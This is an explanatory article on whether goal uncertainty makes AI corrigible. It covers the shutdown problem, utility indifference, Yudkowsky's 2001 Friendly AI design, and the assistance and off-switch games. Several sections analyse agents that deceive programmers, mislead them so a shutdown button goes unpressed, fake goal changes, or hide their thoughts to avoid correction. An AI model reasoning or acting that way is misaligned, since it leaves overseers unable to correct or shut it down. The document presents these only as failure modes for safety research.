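# Goal uncertainty as a reason for AI to accept correction: the 2001 Friendly AI design, assistance games and the off-switch game

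## Why an AI with a fixed goal resists correction, and how uncertainty might help

An artificial agent has goal uncertainty when it assigns probabilities to several accounts of what it should pursue, rather than treating one as settled, as an ordinary agent does. This interests AI safety researchers because such an agent might accept correction. If it may be wrong about its goal, it has something to learn from the people who built it, and so may have its own reason to let them rewrite that goal or switch it off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist such interventions. Deference is a narrower term for leaving a decision to a human, or accepting a human's correction, when the system could do otherwise.

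Two groups have turned the hope into designs, about fifteen years apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the first in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI), written in 2001 for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Computer scientists around Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the second. MIRI then argued that the Berkeley design would not work, which raises an awkward question about its own earlier design.

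### Expected utility and Bayesian updating

Both designs start from decision theory's model of a rational agent. The agent has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Because it seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

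*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts an example that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave in 1931. A photographer must decide whether to travel tomorrow to a country town, where he can work only if the weather is fine. Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him on a fine day and −6 on a wet one, staying at home is worth 0, and he puts the chance of fine weather at 0.6. The expected utility of the trip is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−6) = 3.6, which is higher than that of staying at home, so he goes.

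The 0.6 is his prior, the probability he holds before seeing some new piece of evidence. Suppose he then hears a forecast of rain from a station that is right nine times in ten, whether the next day is fine or wet. Out of a hundred such evenings, sixty come before fine days, and the station wrongly forecasts rain on six of them. The other forty come before wet days, and the station correctly forecasts rain on thirty-six. Six of the forty-two rain forecasts therefore come before a fine day, so his probability of fine weather drops to 6/42, or about 0.14. This is his posterior, and moving from prior to posterior is called Bayesian updating. The trip now has an expected utility of about −3.7, so he stays at home. His beliefs have changed, but his utility function has not. Much of the later dispute depends on this distinction, because an agent can change what it does after learning something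 without changing what it ultimately pursues.

### The fixed goal

Suppose an agent is certain of its utility function U, but its programmers discover that they wrote down the wrong function and want to replace it with another, U*. The agent evaluates this proposal by U, as it evaluates everything else. After the change it would act to raise U*, which in most cases would leave U lower than if it had carried on as before. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change.

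In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification and themselves from harm. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless a designer counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so its own utility function ranks any action that lets someone turn it off very low, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Omohundro allowed three unusual cases in which an agent would change its own utility function: when the function refers to its own stored copy, when storing it takes up significant resources, and when a visible commitment to retaliate would deter an opponent. None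 of these cases helps a programmer who wants to correct a mistake in the utility function.

Making the agent clever enough to understand the mistake does not help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper co-written by Yudkowsky, pointed out that an agent may know its programmers meant U* and still maximise U, because U does not depend on what they meant. This knowledge also gives the agent a motive for deceit. If it expects to be corrected, it can score higher on U by pretending to maximise U* until nobody can interfere.

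All this is deduced from a model and is only as reliable as that model. Soares and colleagues grant that a simple program shuts down when someone presses the button. The problem arises with agents that can think of disabling the shutdown code or persuading the programmers not to press the button. Omohundro predicts that self-improving systems will converge on maximising expected utility, because any departure from it leaves them open to exploitation. That prediction may be wrong, but doubting it does little to settle the dispute over goal uncertainty, because both sides reason about agents that maximise expected utility.

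### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues required a corrigible agent to at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not to manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair or report broken safety measures, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct any subsystems and successors it builds. Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to a single shutdown button to make it manageable. The programmers have a function U<sub>N</sub> for normal operation, which is a first attempt and may be flawed, and a function U<sub>S</sub> that rewards safe shutdown. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when they press the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise maximises U<sub>N</sub>.

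The obvious way to combine U<sub>N</sub> and U<sub>S</sub>, applying U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does, gives the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected value is 6. Suppose it can also mislead the programmers, which lowers the value of normal operation to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to one tenth. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it misleads them. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 reverses the incentive, so the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, even if it has to behave alarmingly to do so.

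What seems to be wanted is a value of shutdown that exactly balances the value of carrying on. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already worked out how to strike such a balance for an AI with explosives wired to it and a guard at the detonator. He adjusted the utility function so that the agent counts the explosion and its absence as equally good, and therefore has no reason to go after the guard. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that has taken action a and then sees the button pressed receives U<sub>S</sub> plus a correction:

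f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a]

Here E stands for expected value. The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same in both cases, so it won't give up any utility, however little, to change the chance of a press.

Unfortunately, the agent also won't give up anything, however small, to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but this takes some time and computation, which lowers U<sub>N</sub>. If it leaves the feature out, shutdown will go badly and U<sub>S</sub> will be low, but the correction makes up the whole difference, so the agent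 leaves it out.

A stranger fault is that, before any press, the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that no press would come. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction gives it the same 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. By the same reasoning, an indifferent agent might arrange its own shutdown after every piece of bad luck.

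Soares and colleagues offered no solution, and thought it possible that no simple combination of the two functions would provide one. Their negative result still shows fairly clearly that removing an agent's motive to resist correction does not give it a motive to keep correction possible. It would have that second motive only if a press of the button had some value under its own goals.

### What free information is worth

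A press could be worth something to the agent if it gave the agent information. For example, the photographer could listen to the nine-in-ten station for free on the evening before his trip, then go if it forecasts fine weather and stay home if it forecasts rain. Over a hundred such evenings, he would travel on fifty-four fine days and four wet ones, for an average of (54 × 10 − 4 × 6) / 100 = 5.16, compared with 3.6 without the forecast. Listening is therefore worth 1.56 to him before he knows what the forecast will be.

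A worse station, right only six times in ten, would not help him. If it forecasts rain, his probability of fine weather falls to 0.5, but the trip still has an expected utility of 2, so he goes whatever the forecast. The station cannot make him worse off in expectation, though, because he can ignore it.

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967, though Torsell traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Number the agent's possible acts j and the possible results of a free observation k, and let f(j, k) be the utility the agent expects from act j if the result is k, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

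Σ<sub>k</sub> max<sub>j</sub> f(j, k) ≥ max<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> f(j, k)

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act for all results. An agent that looks first can still choose the same act every time, so it cannot do worse, and it does strictly better unless one act is best whatever the result. Both designs rely on this theorem, known as the value of information.

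London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the theorem's conditions: the information must be free, the agent's acts must not affect the facts it is uncertain about, its later choices must follow the plan it now endorses, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution. The guarantee can fail in strategic settings, where other people respond to the fact that somebody has acquired information. Unlike a weather station, a person with a hand on a switch has aims, watches the agent, and makes mistakes. How far the theorem still holds when the information comes from such a person is much of what there is to argue about.

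The same reasoning applies when the agent is uncertain about what people want instead of the weather. The agent may not know whether a human would welcome an action it is considering, while the human does know and can either let the action go ahead or press the switch. If the agent aims to do well by that human, a press is evidence that the action was a bad one, so leaving the switch working is like leaving the radio on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe the incentive to defer in their model as "exactly analogous" to the theorem. They also caution that uncertainty affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent can still learn more about its goal; otherwise it acts just as it would with a single goal averaged over all the candidates.

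The theorem also applies to sources of information other than people. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates it, for AI alignment, as the principle that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself. The agent could get information about the goal from the human at the switch, or from its own later self after more observation.

Soares and colleagues doubted in 2015, before either Berkeley paper appeared, that uncertainty about its goal would make an AI accept correction. They imagined programmers who tell an AI to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and let it learn what that involves, trusting that they can always express their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. Such an AI has an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop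 it drugging them. It is uncertain and it learns, but the programmers specified wrongly how it should learn, and that specification is as fixed as the chess robot's goal. The example is deliberately crude and shows only that some forms of uncertainty are useless for correction, which leaves open whether better forms would work.

### The documents in the dispute

In CFAI, published on 15 June 2001, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI treat its goals as hypotheses and its programmers' statements as evidence about them. The Berkeley work began with *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. Games of this kind are now called assistance games. The off-switch game followed, as a preprint in 2016 and in a conference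 volume in 2017. It is a one-step case in which the robot may act, switch itself off or wait for the human's decision.

MIRI's objection, the problem of fully updated deference, is that an agent that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. The page that explains the objection has no clear date but describes the state of research "as of 2017". A public exchange followed in 2022. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a blog post from 3 October that year, presents the page as MIRI's response to CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

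The parties disagree, or should, on four questions. The first is whether uncertainty about the goal produces deference, and the second is how long the deference lasts. The third is whether it matters if the deference ends, since an agent with nothing left to learn may by then have the right goal. The fourth is whether Yudkowsky's 2001 design had the same weakness that MIRI later found in Berkeley's.

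## The 2001 design: goals as hypotheses that can be wrong

The AI that Yudkowsky designed on paper in 2001 wants only one thing for its own sake, which he calls Friendliness. This roughly means what people would recognise as benevolent conduct, such as doing what somebody asks as long as it hurts nobody else. A goal wanted for its own sake is a supergoal. Everything else the AI pursues is a subgoal, which it wants only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to the supergoal. For instance, it may want to improve its own code, but only because a more capable AI could do more good. A subgoal amounts to a belief that one event leads to another, so if the AI gives up the belief, it stops wanting the subgoal.

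Programmers who try to write down what Friendliness consists of will almost certainly get some of it wrong. A summary of CFAI on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, therefore describes the main task as building an AI that wants to learn Friendliness, which is harder than getting it to display a list of behaviours. Yudkowsky's design addresses correction through what he called external reference semantics, which treats the AI's supergoals as hypotheses about Friendliness, something outside the AI. Like other hypotheses, they can be wrong or incomplete. The Singularity Institute had not yet begun to code an AI when he wrote CFAI, so he supported the design with arguments and invented examples.

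### Four conversations about one instruction

CFAI introduces the idea with four short imaginary conversations. In each, a programmer tells an AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

The AI in the first conversation has a fixed goal. The programmer protests that he meant something else and tries to revise the goal, but the AI replies that changing it would make a universe full of copies less likely. It answers "So what?" when he repeats that this isn't what he meant by "love".

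In the second conversation, the programmers have tried to patch the AI by adding a higher goal, which is to make the programmer satisfied with its goal system. This AI gives up the copies without resisting. It then offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction and to convert whole galaxies into satisfied brain matter. When he objects that the things he is satisfied with are what matter, the AI agrees that he is unhappy with its plan but points out that he soon won't be. The patch made his satisfaction the goal, when it was useful only as a sign that the AI had understood him.

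The third AI has a better idea of why the programmer's words matter. It takes them seriously because what he says is usually fairly close to what a saner, better-informed version of himself would say. If he changes his mind, he has probably learned something, so his later statements deserve more weight than his earlier ones. The AI agrees at once to revise its goals, but mentions that it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking. It accepts correction but does not seek it before acting.

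Only the fourth AI asks the programmer before acting. It thinks he probably wants copies of himself, but it remembers having been wrong about its goals before. It weighs a ten-second delay against accidentally destroying the Midwest, and decides to ask. The programmer is horrified, and the relieved AI strengthens the habits of thought that led it to check.

By this stage the programmers have integrated external reference semantics better, added ethical injunctions (rules the AI keeps even when its reasoning in a particular case tells it to break them), and put the AI through exercises in recovering from error. Because they made all these changes, we can't tell from the conversation how much of the improvement comes from uncertainty about the goal. The decision to ask does depend on that uncertainty, though, since an AI certain of its goal would skip the question to save ten seconds. Suppose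 the delay loses 1 unit of utility, a mistaken transformation loses a million, and asking would prevent the mistake. Asking is then worthwhile if the AI puts the chance of a misunderstanding above one in a million.

### Why certainty blocks correction and uncertainty need not

Yudkowsky also presents the first AI's refusal as a calculation. An AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers want to remove G3. If the AI stops them, its future self will keep working for all three, so it predicts that all three of its current supergoals will be fulfilled. If it lets them proceed, its future self will work only for G1 and G2, so it predicts that only those two will be fulfilled. It therefore stops them, for the same reason that an agent certain of U prevents its programmers from replacing U with U*.

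He allows that this does not always hold. If somebody threatened to destroy an AI unless it changed its goals, an AI that wants to grow could do better by changing them than by being destroyed. It would do better still by pretending to change them, if it thought it could do so undetected, so he mentions the case as a theoretical exception and does not recommend it as a method.

Subgoals don't have this problem. For example, an AI that a company sells as a data-mining tool fulfils its users' requests because it is, say, 98 per cent confident that doing so leads to Friendliness. If it finds that fulfilling certain users' requests leads to harm (Yudkowsky's example is Saddam Hussein), it can stop fulfilling them. It loses nothing by stopping, because fulfilling requests was only a means to Friendliness.

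An AI that reflects on its own goals can also approve of such a change before it has any reason to make it. Suppose the AI currently believes that subgoal S1 will lead to G1. It would judge deleting S1 for no reason to be a mistake. But it can see the value of a rule that deletes S1 if contrary evidence arrives, since it expects such evidence only if S1 is useless. It would be irrational for the AI to shield S1 from the evidence, or to raise its stored confidence in S1 from 90 to 100 per cent so that it keeps working on S1. Either step would favour S1 at the expense of G1, which was the only reason for having S1. CFAI assumes that contrary evidence arrives if and only if the subgoal really is undesirable. Real evidence is less reliable than that, but the rule can still be a good one if the evidence is reliable enough to be worth acting on.

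Yudkowsky proposes extending this attitude to supergoals. A subgoal can be mistaken because it may fail to serve its supergoal, but a supergoal has no higher goal to serve, so he has the AI treat Friendliness itself as the standard that its stated supergoals may fail to match. The AI's present account will leave out some of what Friendliness requires, and he calls this missing part the "currently unknown supergoal content". An AI that locked in its present account would give up the chance of ever achieving the rest, just as an AI that locked in S1 would sacrifice G1.

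Under this scheme, the AI should let its programmers change its goals because it may be wrong about Friendliness and they may be able to correct it. It has no separate goal of allowing such changes. Yudkowsky rejects a separate goal as adversarial and prone to failure, and the AI that planned to rewire its programmer's brain shows why. He wanted this reasoning in place by the time an AI could resist changes to its supergoals or work out that it ought to resist them. At that point, the AI would also need to believe that its programmers usually know what the correct supergoals are.

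### What the AI takes itself to be aiming at

Whether any of this works depends on what the AI thinks its goal is. Suppose it stores its idea of Friendliness under the label G0025, and the entry reads "fulfil requests, don't violate volitions" and so on. When the AI reflects on its aim, it might describe it in one of three ways.

The AI might describe its aim as achieving whatever G0025 contains. It could then replace the contents with something much easier to achieve, and the description would still be true. This is wireheading, in which a system tampers with its indicator of success instead of pursuing the success itself. CFAI quotes an early case from Eurisko, a self-modifying program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in a 1983 paper. Eurisko consisted largely of rules of thumb, which it scored for usefulness. One rule quickly rose almost to the maximum score. Lenat eventually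 found that whenever the program came up with a highly rated conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He responded by preventing the program from altering a small part of its code. Yudkowsky expected that to work in the early stages of an AI but not for long.

Alternatively, the AI might treat the description itself as its goal, and try to fulfil requests, avoid violating volitions and so on. This prevents wireheading. If the AI considers overwriting G0025, it judges the resulting future by its current description, finds fewer requests fulfilled, and leaves the entry alone. But it would also reject its programmers' improvements to the description, because a repair, like sabotage, leads to a worse future by its current standard.

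External reference semantics is meant to avoid both faults. The AI's goal is Friendliness itself, which exists apart from anything in its memory. On the evidence so far, it gives its stored description of Friendliness a probability of, say, 92 per cent of being right. Overwriting that description would gain it nothing, because Friendliness itself would not change. But a statement from its programmers might make the description more accurate, so the AI has a reason to listen.

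Yudkowsky argues that an AI can aim at things beyond its own concepts because ordinary concepts refer to outside things from the start. A sceptic might object that whenever the AI looks up what a concept refers to, it only finds another piece of its own thinking. But an AI thinking about the sky has to take an extra step to think about its concept of the sky. It could change the colour in that concept from blue to green, and the sky would stay as it was. If it confused the two, its predictions about what it would see would soon fail, and the failures would lead it to correct the mistake.

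An AI may not notice that it is wrong about Friendliness, whereas it can check a belief about the sky by looking up. Yudkowsky concedes that in ordinary use the AI checks its plans against its current description of Friendliness, because it has no other knowledge of it to check them against. A young AI gets its corrections mainly from what its programmers tell it, so much depends on how it treats what they say.

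### A hundred thousand possible worlds

In the simplest version of the design, the AI believes that its programmers know about Friendliness and that what they type reflects what they know. It therefore treats a programmer's statement, which Yudkowsky calls an affirmation, as evidence about Friendliness, just as a forecast is evidence about the weather. The AI can calculate how much each affirmation should change its beliefs.

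Suppose the AI is considering some action X and thinks it 90 per cent likely that X is Friendly. It also has expectations about what the programmer will do in either case. Yudkowsky has it imagine 100,000 possible worlds, which divide up as follows:

| | Programmer says "X is Friendly" | Programmer says "X is unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
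| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

Each observation rules out some of these worlds. If the AI reads "X is Friendly", 72,100 worlds remain, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, so its confidence that X is Friendly rises from 90 to 99.86 per cent. If it reads "X is unFriendly", 9,009 worlds remain, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them. Its confidence that X is unFriendly then rises from 10 to 99.90 per cent, even though it began by thinking X was much more likely to be Friendly.

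If the programmers say nothing, 18,891 worlds remain, of which 17,991 are Friendly, so the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises to 95.24 per cent. This is because the AI expects programmers to be somewhat more likely to comment on a bad action than on a good one. They comment in 91 per cent of the unFriendly worlds and about 80 per cent of the Friendly ones. Yudkowsky describes the effect as unintended and calls silence a very slight sign of consent.

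A single sentence can overturn a strong prior because the AI thinks the programmer is very unlikely to say it by mistake. In the worlds where X is Friendly, the programmer calls it unFriendly only once in ten thousand times. Yudkowsky uses the same figures earlier in CFAI, in an example about whether curiosity leads to discoveries, and admits there that he made them up, although he chose the proportions deliberately. The conclusion depends heavily on these figures. If programmers mistakenly called 5 per cent of Friendly actions unFriendly, 4,500 Friendly worlds would remain alongside the 9,000 unFriendly ones after the programmer said "X is unFriendly", and the AI's probability that X is unFriendly would rise only to 67 per cent.

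The example ends with the probabilities, but adding utilities shows how much the AI gains by listening to the programmer. Suppose that doing X has a utility of 10 if X is Friendly and −50 if it isn't, while doing nothing has a utility of 0. If the AI goes ahead without hearing from the programmer, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it waits and does X only if the programmer doesn't object, it goes ahead in 89,991 Friendly worlds and 1,000 unFriendly ones out of 100,000. Its expected utility is (89,991 × 10 − 1,000 × 50) / 100,000, or about 8.5. The gain of about 4.5 is the value of the programmer's information, the same kind of gain that the photographer got from his weather station.

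At first, the AI believes that its programmers know about Friendliness because they typed that in. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is circular but thinks it does no great harm, because the AI can test how reliable its programmers' statements are and adjust its trust to match. If they call a hundred statements 99 per cent certain and only ninety-five turn out to be true, it will start to treat their "99 per cent" as 95 per cent. If they exaggerated their certainty to make the AI take warnings seriously, it would therefore learn to discount those warnings.

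The circularity does limit how far the AI can trust its programmers. Untrustworthy programmers would also claim to be trustworthy, so if the AI has some independent reason for doubt, their reassurances cannot remove it. Yudkowsky imagines a mature AI that reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers have greatly overstated their confidence in everything they told it. Its confidence in any affirmation would then be capped at 99.8 per cent, unless it found other grounds for trusting them. The figures of 99.86 and 99.90 per cent in his example would both have to come down. A deliberate lie would do more damage than honest mistakes. An AI that caught its programmers lying about something basic might suspect that they had also lied about how to detect lies, and could end up doubting nearly everything they had taught it.

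Yudkowsky suggests that quantitative probabilities might not be a good idea at all, and objects that a single figure of 90 per cent for a whole description of Friendliness would be too crude. A more mature AI would hold some conclusions about Friendliness firmly and others loosely, and would know that there were large areas it knew nothing about.

### Why the AI would want to be corrected

So far the AI updates its beliefs when somebody tells it something. It would be more useful if it also tried to make sure people could keep telling it things. Yudkowsky derives this from a calculation. Suppose a possible future has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. The future then has at least an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of being Friendly. The chance could be higher because a future might turn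 out to be Friendly by luck even if the description were wrong.

The doubt about the description makes no difference to most decisions. If another future has only a 70 per cent chance of meeting the description, the same discount lowers that chance to 63 per cent, and the AI still prefers the original one. The doubt matters when an action would affect the AI's ability to learn more. It is then desirable to "nail down that last 10%", as Yudkowsky puts it, and therefore undesirable to cut off further evidence about Friendliness.

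Suppose the AI could disable the channel through which its programmers correct it. This would save some effort, so a future without the channel has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the current description, compared with 88 per cent if the channel stays open. An AI certain of its description would disable the channel. But if the description has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a future without the channel is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent likely to be Friendly. Keeping the channel open gives 0.9 × 0.88 = 79.2 per cent from the cases where the description is right. If the programmers would correct the AI in half of the cases where the description is wrong, that adds 5 percentage points, for a total of 84.2 per cent. The uncertain AI therefore keeps the channel open to serve its own supergoal.

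The AI has no idea what the missing 10 per cent contains, so it seems odd that it could want to achieve it. Yudkowsky gives two ways the AI could reason about this. The first is to abstract from the details and observe that asking the programmers is a good way to find out what Friendliness is, whatever it turns out to be. This requires an AI that can generalise from experience and think about abstract properties.

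A less sophisticated AI could go through the possibilities one by one. If Friendliness is X and the AI asks, the programmers will probably say so, and it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing X. If it doesn't ask, the chance is only 50 per cent. The odds of choosing correctly are the same if Friendliness is Y. Since asking is better in either case, the AI can decide to ask before it knows which is true.

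The 50 per cent matters because it means the AI can do no better than a coin toss at picking between X and Y. Suppose instead that it were already 90 per cent sure of X, and that its programmers gave the right answer nine times in ten, whether that was X or Y. If it simply chose X, it would be right 90 per cent of the time. If it asked and they said X, it would choose X with more confidence, but if they said Y, the two would be equally likely. Overall it would still be right 90 per cent of the time, so asking would gain it nothing. The AI's reason to ask depends both on how uncertain it is and on how much better its programmers' judgement is than its own.

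Yudkowsky makes this dependence explicit when he explains why an AI should not hide its thoughts. He describes correction as a chain of causes. The AI's internal states produce data that the programmers can see, and the programmers use these data to work out what the AI believes about Friendliness. They compare this with their own, better understanding and change the AI to bring it closer to that understanding. An AI that understood this process and wanted to be Friendly would regard concealment as self-defeating.

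This reasoning assumes that the programmers understand Friendliness better than the AI does. Yudkowsky accepts that they might instead have a serious misconception that the AI could not talk them out of, in which case hiding from them would be the Friendly thing to do. But he argues that a failure in the AI is more probable and more disastrous than a failure in the programmers, and that the two cases might look the same to the AI. If a future version of the AI concludes that it should hide something, the most likely explanation is that it has gone wrong. The present AI should therefore help build safeguards that its future self cannot get around, such as a readable record of its thoughts that it cannot alter afterwards. This judgement applies to young AIs, which he thought would have less intelligence and common sense than their programmers.

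### When a probability is only a weight

Yudkowsky warns against merely attaching probabilities to an AI's goals. He lists what such a minimal system would require: each supergoal has a probability, the probabilities affect the desirability of the corresponding subgoals, events sometimes change the probabilities, and the AI can imagine a future in which they have changed. A system could meet all of these requirements and still be unsafe.

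However, the numbers might not represent the probability of anything. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." Suppose an AI gives G1 a weight of 0.7 and G2 a weight of 0.3, and adjusts the weights whenever a certain kind of message arrives. Someone could describe it as 70 per cent confident in G1, but it would be equally accurate to say that it wants both goals, wants G1 more, and changes how much it wants each when it receives such a message.

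The difference affects how the AI treats the messages. If the numbers are only weights, an AI that judges the future by its present weights will try to block any message that would change them, much as the AI with three supergoals stopped its programmers from removing one. An AI that judges the future by whatever weights it will have then will try to bring about the messages that make its goals easiest to achieve. Those messages then become its real goal, and the supergoals become mere proxies for them. Yudkowsky considered this the probable outcome unless the designers defined the system very carefully. The AI would seem flexible but would again have a goal that was correct by definition.

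An AI that treats messages as evidence has no such reason to produce them itself. In the table above, "X is Friendly" is informative because programmers rarely say it when X is unFriendly. If the AI typed the sentence itself, and knew it had, the words would appear in all 100,000 worlds, whether X was Friendly or not. They would rule none of them out, and the AI's confidence would stay at 90 per cent. But this protection works only while the AI keeps track of where a message came from and why its source is worth believing.

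Yudkowsky suggests starting to teach this with a typo. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", notices the error, retypes the sentence correctly, and explains that she hit the wrong key. If the AI can follow the explanation, it learns that she meant something other than what she typed. Later lessons would cover mistakes in the programmer's thinking, where she typed exactly what she meant but had her facts wrong.

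It is much harder to teach an AI to recognise a mistake in its programmers' values or in its own design. External reference semantics lets the AI doubt the content of its supergoals, but gives it no way to represent a flaw in the structure of the goal system. Yudkowsky therefore considered it necessary but not sufficient for an AI whose intelligence was growing rapidly. CFAI adds further layers on top of it, shaper/anchor semantics and causal validity semantics, so that the AI can examine where its programmers' moral judgements come from and whether its own design is sound.

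## Assistance games and the off-switch game

The Berkeley researchers came to goal uncertainty from robotics and machine learning. Since the late 1990s, Russell and others had been developing inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm uses a person's behaviour to infer a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would make the behaviour sensible. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that the method was inadequate as it stood, although it seems to offer a way to give a machine human goals without anyone writing them down.

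They pointed out that a robot shouldn't adopt the goals it observes as its own. If it watches a woman in the morning, it will learn that she wants coffee, and it should then want her to have coffee rather than want coffee for itself. The remedy is to give the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward, and let it learn what she finds rewarding.

They also objected that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people do each task as efficiently as they can. Someone who quickly makes herself a coffee doesn't teach much to a robot watching her. She could instead explain the steps, show it where she keeps the spare supplies, and tell it what to do if the pot is left on the heat. The robot could ask what a button is for, or try making coffee under her guidance, even if the result is undrinkable. A model of such exchanges must include two active parties who both know that one of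 them is still learning.

### The rules of an assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. Each possible value of a parameter θ stands for one account of what the human wants. The reward function R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ) assigns a number to every combination of state, human action, robot action and value of θ.

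The game starts in a state drawn at random, along with a value of θ, from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and score the same reward. Both try to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. The robot is therefore trying to maximise a function it doesn't know. It can't work out θ from its score, because its strategy may depend only on the states and actions it has seen.

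The robot learns about θ, which stands for what the human wants, from her behaviour. For each possible θ, it has some expectation of what a human with those wants would do, and it uses Bayesian updating to revise its probabilities after each of her actions. She knows this and can choose her actions partly to teach the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with an example about making paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make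 one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the best equilibrium, she does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, the possible totals over both turns, 92 staples or 51 of each item, are worth the same to her.

In an assistance game, the human and the robot share a reward that only the human knows, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without either being told to. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of reward parameters, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to inform it than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the result concerns how people ought to teach such a robot, and real people may teach it differently.

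At the end of the office-supplies game, the robot acts alone and can't learn anything more about θ, so it chooses based on the average value of θ. If it considers all values between 0 and 1/3 equally likely, it acts as if it knew that θ was 1/6.

Before the Berkeley work, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had studied assistants that infer a person's hidden goal from what she does, with applications from sorting email to helping people with disabilities. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), they showed that choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete, and so extremely hard to compute in general, even when every action has a predictable result. They treated the person as part of the assistant's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a second player, which was necessary for the model to represent her reasons for teaching the assistant.

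Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that they could find the best pair of strategies by solving a problem with a single decision-maker, in which the robot need only track the current state and its current probabilities for θ. Without this reduction, including the human as a player could have made the game far harder to solve. The proof assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is not feasible with real people. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) applies the model to a game in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the human knows which shape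 she wants.

### Russell's three principles

Russell turned the model into a general proposal for AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He repeats its three principles in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The only objective of a machine is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

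He intends these principles as guidance for the people who design machines. An assistance game is one way to make them precise. The shared reward expresses the first principle, the hidden θ expresses the second, and the robot's learning from human actions expresses the third.

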